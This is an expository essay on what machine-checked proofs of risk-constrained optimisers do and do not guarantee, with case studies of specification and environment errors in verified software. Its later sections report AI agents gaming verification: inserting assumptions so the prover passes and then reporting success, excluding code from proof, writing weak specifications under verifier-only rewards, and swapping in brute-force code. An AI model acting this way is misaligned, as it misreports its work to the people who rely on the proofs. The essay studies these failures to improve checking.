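# What a Verified Optimiser Does Not Guarantee: Incomplete Risk Models and Quality Functions

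## What a selection contract is and what its proof establishes

An optimiser is a program that searches a set of options for the one with the best score. Where a bad choice can hurt someone, designers often restrict the program to options whose estimated risk is low enough. A delivery firm might choose routes this way, and researchers have tried something similar, in simulation, for software that adjusts insulin doses. Computer scientists can prove that such a program meets its written specification and have a second program check the proof line by line. How much anyone can conclude about safety from the proof depends on where the scores and risk estimates come from.

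A selection contract is a formal promise that an optimiser returns the highest-quality candidate whose estimated risk is within a budget, or abstains if no candidate qualifies. The phrase is a description rather than an established term, but software verification and machine learning both have closely related ideas under other names.

### Candidates, scores and a budget

The options on the list are the candidates. A quality function, Q, scores how good each candidate is, and a risk model, R, estimates how much harm each may cause. The risk budget, b, is the largest estimated risk the contract allows. The admissible set contains every candidate c with R(c) ≤ b. If that set is empty, the optimiser abstains, meaning it returns no candidate and leaves the decision to a person or a fallback procedure.

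The true risk, H, is the harm a candidate would actually risk, whether or not R counts it. H is not in the contract because nobody can give the program a table of its values.

Suppose a dispatcher must send a van by one of five routes. Q is the number of minutes a route saves, R is the predicted number of vehicle collisions per 100,000 trips (R counts no other harm), and b is 2. The figures are invented.

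| Route | Q (minutes saved) | R (predicted collisions per 100,000 trips) | Admissible at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1.0 | yes |
| B | 15 | 1.8 | yes |
| C | 18 | 1.6 | yes |
| D | 20 | 3.0 | no |
| E | 9 | 0.5 | yes |

Route D saves the most time but exceeds the budget. Of the other four, C saves the most, so the optimiser returns C. The result depends on the budget b. The optimiser returns D at b = 3 and A at b = 1.5, and it abstains at b = 0.4.

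### The contract as a specification

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) gave programmers a compact way to state what a piece of code should do. In the notation now usual, {P} S {T} means that if the precondition P is true before program S starts, then the postcondition T is true when S finishes.

A selection contract has a modest precondition: the list of candidates is finite, b is a number, and Q and R give an ordinary number for every candidate. "Ordinary" rules out "not a number", a special floating-point value for results such as zero divided by zero. Every test of whether this value is larger or smaller than something comes out false, so if the first admissible candidate had it as its quality, a program that looks for something larger would never replace that candidate.

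The postcondition has three clauses. Write r for what the optimiser returns, which is either a candidate or "none".

1. If r is a candidate, it is on the list and R(r) ≤ b.
2. If r is a candidate, then Q(c) ≤ Q(r) for every candidate c on the list with R(c) ≤ b.
3. If r is "none", then no candidate c on the list has R(c) ≤ b.

Clauses 1 and 3 together mean that the optimiser abstains exactly when the admissible set is empty. Clause 2 determines which candidate it returns, except when there is a tie. Clause 3 is easy to forget, but without it a program that always abstains would satisfy the rest of the contract.

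Verification shows that a program meets this specification, but it cannot show that the specification captures what people need from the program. That requires validation.

### The proof

The simplest program that fulfils the contract checks the candidates one at a time and stores the best admissible one so far. Here n is the length of the list and k is the number of candidates already checked.

```
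best ← none
k ← 0
while k < n:
    c ← candidate number k + 1
    if R(c) ≤ b and (best = none or Q(c) > Q(best)):
        best ← c
    k ← k + 1
return best
```

Testing the program on the five routes shows only that it works on those five. A proof has to cover every list of every length, and the usual tool for that is a loop invariant. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, define it as a condition that holds once the initial assignments have run (initiation) and that, if it holds before a pass through the loop body, holds again afterwards (consecution). It therefore holds after any number of passes. They describe a good invariant as a more general form of the postcondition, which becomes the postcondition itself when the loop stops.

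That recipe works here almost without thought. Take the three clauses and replace "on the list" by "among the first k candidates":

- If best is a candidate, it is among the first k and R(best) ≤ b.
- If best is a candidate, no admissible candidate among the first k has a higher Q.
- If best is "none", none of the first k candidates is admissible.

Initiation is immediate because at k = 0 no candidates have been examined, best is "none", and the last clause holds vacuously.

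For consecution, suppose the invariant holds at k and let c be the next candidate. If R(c) > b, c is inadmissible, so the set of admissible candidates stays the same and the program leaves best unchanged. If R(c) ≤ b and best is "none", c is the first admissible candidate, so the program stores it and c is unbeaten. If R(c) ≤ b and best already holds some candidate d, the program compares qualities. When Q(c) ≤ Q(d), it keeps d, which is still unbeaten. When Q(c) > Q(d), it stores c, which is unbeaten because every earlier admissible candidate e satisfies Q(e) ≤ Q(d) < Q(c). The invariant therefore holds at k + 1 in every case.

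The loop stops when k = n. At that point the first k entries are the whole list, so the invariant is the same as the contract. The loop must reach this point because n − k is a whole number that falls by one at each pass and cannot go below zero. Hoare's original rules did not cover termination, so a proof using them guaranteed a result only if the program finished. Furia and colleagues prove termination with a decreasing quantity of this kind, called a loop variant.

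On the five routes, the program sets best to A, then to B because 15 is greater than 12, then to C because 18 is greater than 15. D fails the test on R, and E passes it but saves only 9 minutes, so the program returns C.

A careful reader can check a proof this short, but people use software for longer ones. Furia and colleagues ran annotated versions of nearly all their algorithms, including a scan for the largest element of an array, through an automatic verifier called Boogie. In proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle/HOL, by contrast, a person or another program writes out the proof, and a small piece of trusted code, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. The seL4 project uses Isabelle/HOL to verify its operating-system kernel. Isabelle/HOL's engineers kept the code that users must trust as small as they could.

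"Machine-checked" therefore has a narrow and useful meaning. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026), a statistics paper with a Lean appendix, is unusually explicit about it. The appendix reserves "kernel-checked" for statements proved, as formalised, with no hypotheses beyond those in the claim. It marks another result as depending on extra hypotheses and several more as proved only on paper, and it states that the paper as a whole is not fully verified. The words "as formalised" matter because the formal statement may differ from the intended claim. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) used software to translate mathematics problems into Lean, and a manual audit found only about 43% of the resulting proofs faithful to the problem.

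### Why the proof holds for any R and any Q

The four cases use only the comparison of R(c) with b, the comparison of two values of Q, and the rule that if x ≤ y and y < z then x < z. They use no facts about collisions or minutes, so the theorem holds for every finite list, every Q, every R and every b. The dispatcher's functions are one instance among infinitely many.

Some of the other instances are absurd. Suppose a programmer gets the sign wrong, so that the risk model returns 3.5 minus the intended figure. The risks of A to E become 2.5, 1.7, 1.9, 0.5 and 3.0. Now B, C and D are admissible, and the optimiser returns D, which has the most predicted collisions on the original figures. All three clauses hold. If the programmer instead leaves R as intended and replaces Q by its negative, the optimiser returns E, the slowest admissible route, and the proof again holds unchanged.

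This generality is what makes the theorem worth having, because the engineers need to prove it only once and can update the risk model every week. It also marks the theorem's limit. Clause 1 gives R(r) ≤ b. What the people on the road care about is H(r) ≤ b, and to get there one needs a further premise:

if H(c) ≤ R(c) for every admissible candidate c, then H(r) ≤ R(r) ≤ b.

The premise is a claim about roads, drivers and weather, so it needs evidence about them, which the loop invariant does not provide.

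### What the proof takes on trust

For the dispatcher, the full list of things that have to be right, and that the proof does not examine, runs as follows.

- The risk model R. The program compares R(c) with b and compares it with nothing in the world.
- The quality function Q. "Minutes saved" is presumably a traffic forecast, and "highest quality" means highest according to that forecast.
- The budget b. Somebody decided that 2 collisions per 100,000 trips was tolerable and 3 was not.
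- The candidate list. Clause 2 ranges over five routes, so a sixth route that is both faster and safer, but which nobody entered, does not count against it.
- The input data. A sound formula for R gives a wrong number if the road map behind it is two years old.
- The software and hardware outside the proof. These include the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the code that passes the choice on to the driver.

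Verification researchers have known from the start that a proof holds only if the implementation conforms to the axioms it uses. Hoare made his method conditional on this, and illustrated it with integer arithmetic. A computer stores integers only up to some maximum. Adding 1 to that maximum halts the program on one machine, leaves the result at the maximum on another, and wraps round to zero on a third. All three machines obey the same basic axioms for non-negative integers. If a quality score overflowed on the third machine, an excellent route would drop to the bottom of the ranking.

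The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, is an example of a large project with a list of trusted parts. The article *seL4* in *Communications of the ACM* reports a machine-checked proof from an abstract specification down to the C code. The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The developers have since extended the proof to the binary on some processor architectures. The project's list still includes assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, hardware and direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor.

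seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* defends such assumptions on the grounds that an exhaustive list reduces what people must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few specific pieces they can inspect. That is a fair argument for a kernel whose assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, is about 600 lines long. It applies less well to a selection contract, because the single assumption "R is right" covers everything that can go wrong on a road, which is more than anyone can quickly inspect. Trustworthy Systems also concedes that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

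### Seldonian algorithms

The contract above treats R as given. A well-known family of machine-learning methods takes on part of the job of justifying it. In 2019 Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published a framework in the journal *Science* and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes a function g that measures some undesirable behaviour, with g(θ) > 0 meaning that a solution θ misbehaves, and picks a tolerated failure probability δ. A Seldonian algorithm a, which takes a data set D and returns a solution a(D), must satisfy

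Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The randomness is in the data. If one drew many complete data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about a fraction δ of the runs would return a misbehaving solution.

Their regression algorithm gets this guarantee by splitting the data. It uses 20% of the records to choose a single candidate that looks accurate and seems likely to pass a safety test. It then runs the test on the other 80%, which played no part in the choice, by computing an upper bound on the undesirable quantity. In the strict version, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, the bound is the sample mean plus (range) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m), where m is the number of samples and the range is the width of the interval in which they can fall. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

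Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The Seldonian variants kept the gap in average error between men and women within 0.05 with roughly 95% probability. The researchers also tested insulin policies in a diabetes simulator. A conventional algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. All the patients were simulated, and the researchers did not offer either algorithm for direct clinical use.

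A Seldonian algorithm guarantees clause 1 with probability 1 − δ. In one respect this guarantee is stronger, because g is an actual expected value over the distribution the data come from, whereas R may be any estimate. The algorithm offers no equivalent of clause 2, because it tries to maximise its objective but need not succeed. Clause 3 fails because "No Solution Found" can mean either that no acceptable solution exists or that there is too little data to certify one. An earlier preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), acknowledges that an algorithm which always returns "No Solution Found" is Seldonian, and relies on the designer's objective to give that algorithm a low score.

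Too little data is a serious possibility when harms are rare. Suppose the dispatcher had trip records for route C, each marked "collision" or "no collision", and wanted 95% confidence. Hoeffding's margin shrinks to 1 collision per 100,000 trips only after about 15 billion trips. An exact binomial bound needs far fewer, but it still takes about 150,000 trips without a single collision to bring the upper limit down to 2 per 100,000. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that strict bounds can require impractical amounts of data. They define quasi-Seldonian algorithms, which need less data. These algorithms use approximate tools such as Student's t-test, which rely on assumptions that are reasonable but not quite true.

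The guarantee for the regression algorithm also assumes that the records are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and g is an average over that same distribution. If next year's applicants differ from those in the data, the inequality still holds for the old population, but nobody has shown that it holds for the new one. Thomas and colleagues state at the outset that the framework also does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

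Later work varies the contract. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for synthesising control policies, returns a policy together with a reward floor γ. With confidence 1 − δ, the chance of meeting a scenario in which the policy breaks a safety constraint or earns less than γ is at most ε. This replaces clause 2's maximum with a guaranteed minimum quality. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out a practical limit of Seldonian algorithms, which can certify the solutions they return but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained.

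Bourigault and colleagues show how many problems a selector can leave unanswered when it is allowed to abstain. Their selector either returns the most frequently sampled answer that Lean has proved or abstains, and its risk certificate covers only accepted answers. The certificate also assumes that examples are drawn independently from the population on which the selector will be used. With a weak translator into Lean, the stricter version of the selector abstained on every problem in all 20 trial splits of the data. With a better translator, it obtained a certificate in 17 of the 20 splits, accepted about 48% of the problems and was right on 98% of those.

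### Admissibility Alignment

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, January 2026) proposes a filter that is closer in structure to the contract. AI systems that act in the world would apply it to their candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) before acting. A scenario generator produces many possible futures, and the system simulates each policy in all of them. From these runs it estimates the probability that the policy violates a constraint and the policy's conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs. A policy is admissible if both figures are within limits set by the institution in charge. The system then compares expected utility among the admissible policies only. If there are none, it escalates to a human or aborts.

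If Q is expected utility and R is the pair of risk estimates, this contract describes filter-then-maximise with abstention. To implement it, the scan proved above would need only a longer test in its "if" line.

Duffey illustrates the idea with a toy simulation of 20 steps. Conditions start out normal, turn bad with probability 0.02 at each step, and then stay bad. An aggressive policy and a conservative one have nearly the same expected utility, 8.75 and 8.87, but the aggressive one breaks the constraint (by ending with a total utility of −40 or lower) in 7.8% of 200,000 runs and the conservative one in 2.0%. The filter rejects the aggressive policy, though maximising expected utility alone would also have selected the conservative one. Both failure rates follow from the 0.02 that Duffey assumed. The conservative policy can reach −40 only if conditions turn bad at the first step, which has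 probability 0.02, and the aggressive policy fails if they turn bad within the first four steps, which has probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%.

Duffey acknowledges that every result is conditional on the declared scenario generator, values and thresholds. Admissibility Alignment also describes a "proof-carrying" selection step, whose output includes a certificate of the thresholds, estimates and comparisons so that an auditor can replay the decision. The certificate records one calculation, and a correct record would replay perfectly even if the generator were bad. The paper proposes an architecture and gives no machine-checked proof of an implementation. Engineers could probably verify the selection step without much trouble, but they would still be taking the generator, among other things, on trust.

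## Specification error: how a correct proof can be about the wrong thing

The proof about the dispatcher's optimiser guarantees a limit on true risk only if a premise about the world is true, and nearly every verified program depends on such a premise. If the premise is false, or if the engineers proved the wrong statement, the program can fail the people who rely on it even if the proof has no mistakes. Philosophers and computer scientists argued in the 1980s about how much this matters. Researchers have since searched verified software for faults, and their results show where these faults tend to occur.

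### From a proved program to a need in the world

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated statements about how the environment behaves, whatever the machine does, from statements about what people want the machine to bring about. In their usage, a specification is a statement of what people want that mentions only things at the boundary between machine and environment, such as sensor readings and commands. A programmer can therefore implement it without knowing anything else about the world. A requirement may mention anything, including things that no sensor detects. The engineers have to show that

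environment assumptions, specification ⊢ requirement

where "⊢" means that the statement on the right follows logically from those on the left.

For the dispatcher, the specification gives R(r) ≤ b, the requirement is H(r) ≤ b, and the environment assumption is that H(c) ≤ R(c) for every admissible candidate c.

The general argument runs as follows.

1. A program proof establishes that a program satisfies a formal statement.
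2. The need that the program serves concerns the world, for example that few people get hurt.
3. The need follows from the formal statement only with the help of assumptions about the environment.
4. At least some of those assumptions are empirical, so observation could show them to be false and deduction from the program text could not show them to be true.
5. Therefore the proof alone does not establish the need.

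The word "alone" limits the conclusion. The argument is also weaker when the need is nearly formal. For example, someone who wants the largest number in a list needs little beyond the formal statement and a working computer.

Engineers can move assumptions inside the proof, for example by writing equations for a van's braking distance into the formal model and deriving a bound on collisions from them. This is worth doing because it makes the assumptions explicit and lets a machine check the derivation. But the equations are then premises of the theorem, and someone still has to check them by measuring the van's brakes.

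### Smith, Fetzer and the replies

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that every program acts on the world through a model that leaves most of the world out. His opening example is a false alarm in October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large missile attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers had not considered. A correctness proof compares the program with a specification, and both rest on the same model. No comparable theory relates the model to the world, so Smith suggested replacing the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

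The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). An algorithm is an abstract object that people can prove theorems about, but a running program is a physical process whose behaviour depends on circuits, power supplies and temperature. Axioms that hold by definition for an abstract machine become empirical claims when applied to a physical one, and may be false. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in principle, guarantee how a running program will perform.

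The article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, and in 1989 ten researchers, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, wrote an angry letter to the journal saying that Fetzer had misunderstood the practice and goals of verification. They had a point, since in 1969 Hoare had already made his method conditional on how the implementation behaves. But anyone who defends verification on these grounds accepts most of Fetzer's thesis and denies only that it was new to people in the field.

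Another reply is that the argument applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge proves something about idealised beams, and the steel may have a flaw, but nobody concludes the calculation is worthless. In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise discussed program proofs as mathematics about a model. On this view, a proof is useful to the extent that the model fits.

Testing also depends on assumptions. A tester who runs a program on a thousand inputs has to assume that the next input will resemble them and that the machine will behave tomorrow as it did today. The tester also needs some idea of the right answer, which amounts to a specification and may be wrong. So the fact that proof depends on assumptions is no reason to prefer testing. Testing does have one advantage that bears on Fetzer's argument, which is that it can expose a false assumption nobody had written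 down, because it runs the compiled program on a real computer, sometimes with real network traffic.

Fetzer was right about the logic, but an engineer cannot work out by logic how often the assumptions fail or which ones fail most. Four kinds of fault can keep a valid proof from showing that a system does what is needed, and all four could affect the dispatcher.

- Unverified code around the proof: the optimiser correctly returns route C, and a faulty messaging routine sends the driver down B.
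- A false environment assumption: the engineers assume that the map shows a closed bridge within the hour, but the update takes a day.
- A wrong specification: somebody types R(r) ≥ b instead of R(r) ≤ b, and the proof establishes the wrong condition.
- An incomplete specification: the three clauses are right, but no clause requires an answer before the van has to leave.

A single failure can involve more than one of these.

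### Unverified code around the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. These systems keep copies of the same data on several computers and must keep them consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. Each had a machine-checked proof and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and used a fuzzer, a program that deliberately disturbs the network and file system. They also checked whether bugs in one system occurred in the others.

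The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang, and others corrupted or lost data. Verdi, for example, saved a snapshot of its state after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data. Verdi also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client's text contained any, so a client could insert a second command into a single request.

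The faults in the tools were worse in one respect, because they undermined the proofs themselves. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's first message and ignored a later one reporting that the prover had crashed, so after a crash it reported any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues discovered this because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash.

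Program proofs often also assume that the compiler is correct, as the original seL4 proof did. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program, provided the source has no undefined behaviour. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) note that CompCert has nevertheless had bugs, some of which could have produced wrong code without a warning. They analyse how the compiler is built to identify where such errors could enter.

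An error could lie in Coq, the proof assistant in which CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler and its proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of about one critical bug found in Coq per year. They consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would stumble on such a bug, use it by accident to justify a faulty optimisation, and then miss the result in testing. An error could also lie in the translation of the Coq code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, or in the connection between the translated code and handwritten OCaml.

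In a small example from the paper, a programmer declares in Coq that an outside function f always returns a number of at least 3, then links f to OCaml code that returns 0. It can be proved in Coq that the test "f is at least 3" always succeeds, but the test fails when the program runs. Monniaux and Boulmé found no declaration of this kind in CompCert's source code.

### False assumptions about the environment

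On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw with a tailwind the crew did not expect. Airliners slow down partly by reversing the engines' thrust and raising ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that press the wheels onto the runway. Either could be disastrous in the air, so the A320's software allowed them only when sensors indicated the aircraft was on the ground. The software required weight on both main landing-gear legs for reverse thrust, and either that or wheels turning faster than 72 knots for the spoilers.

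The crew had banked the aircraft slightly to allow for a crosswind, so it touched down on its right leg first. The left leg followed about nine seconds later, and meanwhile the wheels slid on the water without turning fast enough. Too little runway remained by the time the spoilers and reversers came on. The aircraft ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two people died. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the main cause and the limits on the braking systems as a contributing factor.

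In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the fault lay in the assumption connecting the specification to the requirement. The requirement was that the braking systems work whenever the aircraft is on the runway and never in the air. The specification tied them to weight and wheel speed, on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway has weight on both landing gear legs or fast-turning wheels. For nine seconds that assumption was false. The software was not machine-checked, but a proof would not have helped, because the software did what its specification required.

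Some of the bugs around the three distributed systems have the same form. Chapar implements algorithms whose designers assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which may drop or duplicate packets. Fonseca and colleagues showed that one duplicate packet could make a server apply an old update over a newer one. A user could then see the reply to a message but not the message itself. A single lost packet could hide the update it carried, and later ones, from everyone using the server that missed it.

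Limits on memory caused a similar problem in Verdi. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server crashed while trying to list the missing entries, because it overflowed the stack, a limited area of working memory. The function responsible came from verified code, but its proof was about a mathematical function, which has no memory limit.

### Wrong specifications

A specification is often shorter than the program it describes, and engineers hope that this makes its errors easier to see. Outsiders could test this hope when Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its verification of a C library that other AWS software uses. The engineers had written 169 "unit proofs", each of which calls a function on arbitrary inputs that meet stated assumptions and asserts what should be true afterwards. A bounded model checker searches executions up to a set size for any that break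 an assertion.

Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year adapting all 169 proofs to a different model checker, SeaHorn, and most of them to a third tool. They describe six faults in the specifications, at least three of which had been there for two years or more. One was in the definition of a valid byte buffer. A buffer has a capacity and a length, which is the part of the capacity in use. The definition required only enough memory for the length, when it should have required enough for the capacity, so an empty buffer with a capacity of ten bytes and no memory behind it counted as valid. After Priya and colleagues reported this, AWS reviewed all its proofs of this type and fixed many related problems.

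In a second fault, restricted inputs hid an error in the specification. A function multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the result is too large to store, but the specification's assertion checked whether their *sum* would be too large. To save computing time, the AWS engineers had restricted one of the numbers to zero or the largest possible value, and the wrong assertion never failed on those inputs. SeaHorn could handle the full range and produced a counterexample. AWS then corrected the assertion, but in the version of the library prepared for its model checker, the multiplication function calls the same built-in overflow test that the new assertion uses. The proof therefore compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that the library would run.

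AI systems now draft specifications as well, so how often those specifications are wrong is a practical question. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that write programs and proofs in Lean. It consists of 43 existing software projects turned into Lean repositories, with 2,705 specifications in total. AI agents translated the projects and drafted the specifications, and human curators reviewed each stage. The researchers then let agents challenge the specifications by submitting a proof that a specification was false of the reference program, that no program could satisfy it, or that several specifications contradicted one another.

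This audit found 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories. In 18 cases a definition's meaning had changed in translation, and in 17 a necessary condition was missing. Two specifications for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, contradicted each other, and human reviewers had missed it. One required the program to accept "=" as padding, and the other required it to reject every character in a range that included "=".

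The 38 defective specifications are about 1.4% of the total, but this percentage should be read with caution. Sixteen were in a single repository, and Ye and colleagues warn that defects with a common cause are not independent. Their count also excludes defects in repositories that they did not bring up to release quality. The audit could detect only false or contradictory specifications, so a true specification with too little content would pass.

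### Incomplete specifications

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both parties. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described an attack, known as KRACK, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

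The attacker does not need the key. The phone installs it after the third message and sends the fourth, which the attacker blocks. The access point receives no answer, so it resends the third message, as the standard requires. The phone then installs the same key again and resets the counter that ensures it encrypts every packet differently. New packets reuse old encryption sequences, and an attacker who can guess the content of one packet can work out the content of another. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that none of this contradicts the earlier proof. The key stays secret throughout, but the proof did not model how devices install it, so it placed no limit on how often they may do so.

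Users of a system like IronFleet generally expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. They added a comment to the code. An application programmer who assumed that the specification guaranteed exactly-once execution could have lost data.

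AI agents that write the code, the specification and the proof can leave gaps in all three. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a collection of security software that such agents wrote at the German company secunet using SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The prover accepted all 49,280 proof obligations, the individual facts it had to establish, but the software still contained defects.

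One error was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. Under the standard, each session key is a hash of four items in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. The opening handshake appeared to work because it did not depend on the order. The first encrypted packet failed when Philipp tried the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would presumably have connected to each other without trouble.

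Another defect was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The agent's encoding routine always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the scheme's smallest parameter set. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the agents had proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access. No formal statement described what the encoder should compute, so the specification seems incomplete rather than wrong. The agents also proved only the absence of run-time errors for the collection's other post-quantum schemes and, apart from some parsing code, its protocol software. They proved full functional correctness mainly for simpler components such as hash functions and the AES cipher. The total of 49,280 obligations does not show which properties the agents proved.

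Running time is also easy to omit from a specification. One *Vero* repository solves the assignment problem, such as matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, with the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient but intricate. Agents based on two different companies' models, free to choose their own implementation, replaced it with code that tries every possible matching, and could then prove every specification. The code returns correct matchings, and the specifications don't limit how long it may take. With 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings, and Ye and colleagues concede that the code would be unusable in production.

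Training can encourage incomplete specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They counted a generated specification as at least as strong as a reference specification if it accepted every input the reference accepted and its guarantees implied the reference's. When they rewarded their largest model only for valid syntax and passing the verifier, 92.6% of its specifications passed, but only 37.3% were at least as strong as the reference. With an extra reward for strength, 85.9% passed and 55.3% were at least as strong.

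One program in the study finds the letter "p" in a grid. The reference specification requires it to return a position that contains a "p". Yan and colleagues trained one model with rewards only for syntax and verification, and the specification it wrote required only that the position be within the grid or just outside it. A program that always returned the top left corner would satisfy that specification.

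The researchers also sorted 115 failures of a smaller model, which they had trained with the strength reward. Sixty were weak specifications, 51 were specifications that the verifier could not prove, and 4 were trivial, such as "ensures true". Weak specifications therefore made up 52% of the failures, but this does not estimate how common they were among all the model's specifications. The references came from another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the "weak" group included some cases in which the software could not parse the comparison. The comparison between rewards is more informative, because it shows that using a verifier's approval as the sole target selects for specifications that are easy to prove.

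Agents can also narrow what the verifier checks. Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations, so it inserted statements that made the prover assume them, then reported success. After a reviewer noticed and Philipp banned the practice, the agent began excluding parts of the code from proof.

### Checking a specification before relying on it

Engineers can test a specification in several ways, and each one has its own blind spot.

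A vacuity check looks for proofs that succeed because there was nothing to prove. Suppose a typo made the optimiser's precondition require both b ≥ 0 and b < 0. No input satisfies both, so no execution could break the contract, and a verifier would approve any program. Priya and colleagues used SeaHorn to test whether an execution could reach each assertion. In the proof for a function that swaps two items in a queue, someone had written "and" instead of "or", so the assertion sat behind a condition that could never be true. AWS's coverage report had shown for at least two years that the line never ran, but such reports also list harmless unused code, and apparently nobody followed it up.

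The check can miss an unreachable assertion if the compiler deletes it before SeaHorn analyses it, and the warnings about deleted code are too numerous to be much use. An assertion can also be reachable but useless. One of the models in *Re:Form* produced the guarantee "500 ≤ 5000", which is true and reachable but irrelevant.

Mutation testing changes the program and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds after somebody disables part of the code, the specification does not require that part. For example, if an engineer replaced the optimiser's last line with "return none" and the verifier accepted the change, clause 3 would be missing from the specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random, and it rediscovered IronFleet's missing exactly-once requirement. It needed 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts on average, depending on which function they targeted.

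A person has to interpret each surviving mutant, since the disabled code may have done nothing that users care about. Mutation also can't reveal a harm that is absent from both the code and the specification, such as one the risk model does not count, because it can only disable behaviour that exists in the program. A strict but wrong specification will reject the mutants just as a good one would.

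People can also test a specification directly by deriving consequences from it and checking whether they are acceptable. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single "add one" request could leave the counter at any value. This unacceptable result exposed the gap. They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write such tests. The method depends on somebody thinking of the right question, and it doesn't establish whether the highest-level specification is right.

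The *Vero* audit automates part of this work by having agents search for refutations. One agent found 33 of the 38 defects and another found 30, with 25 in common. During repairs, a second auditor also rejected a proposed correction that was unsound. But an auditor that looks for contradictions cannot detect a specification that every program satisfies, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not establish completeness.

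Comparison with an independent source can reveal some of what these methods miss. Official test data exposed the FrodoKEM error, although the data for the smallest parameter set had not, and comparison with OpenSSH exposed the swapped items. The source must be independent because, as Philipp notes, an agent that writes both the code and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into each.

### Evidence in favour of proof

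The same studies contain good evidence that proof works on what it covers. For comparison with the verified prototypes, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of confirmed bug reports from four unverified distributed systems in practical use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers stress that the totals are not comparable, because the unverified systems are larger, have many more features and had far more users to report problems. Three prototypes are also a small sample, and the search may have missed bugs. Still, these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and a determined search found no protocol bugs in the verified versions.

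Their explanation is that verification adds redundancy. In unverified code, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. A verified component can break a proved property only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that happens to hide it. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and the researchers found no shim bugs in it.

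Compilers provide a second comparison. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study in which Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. CompCert's developers had verified its middle, optimising stages, and Yang's team reported in 2011 that these stages had none of the bugs it had found in the same stages of every other compiler it tested.

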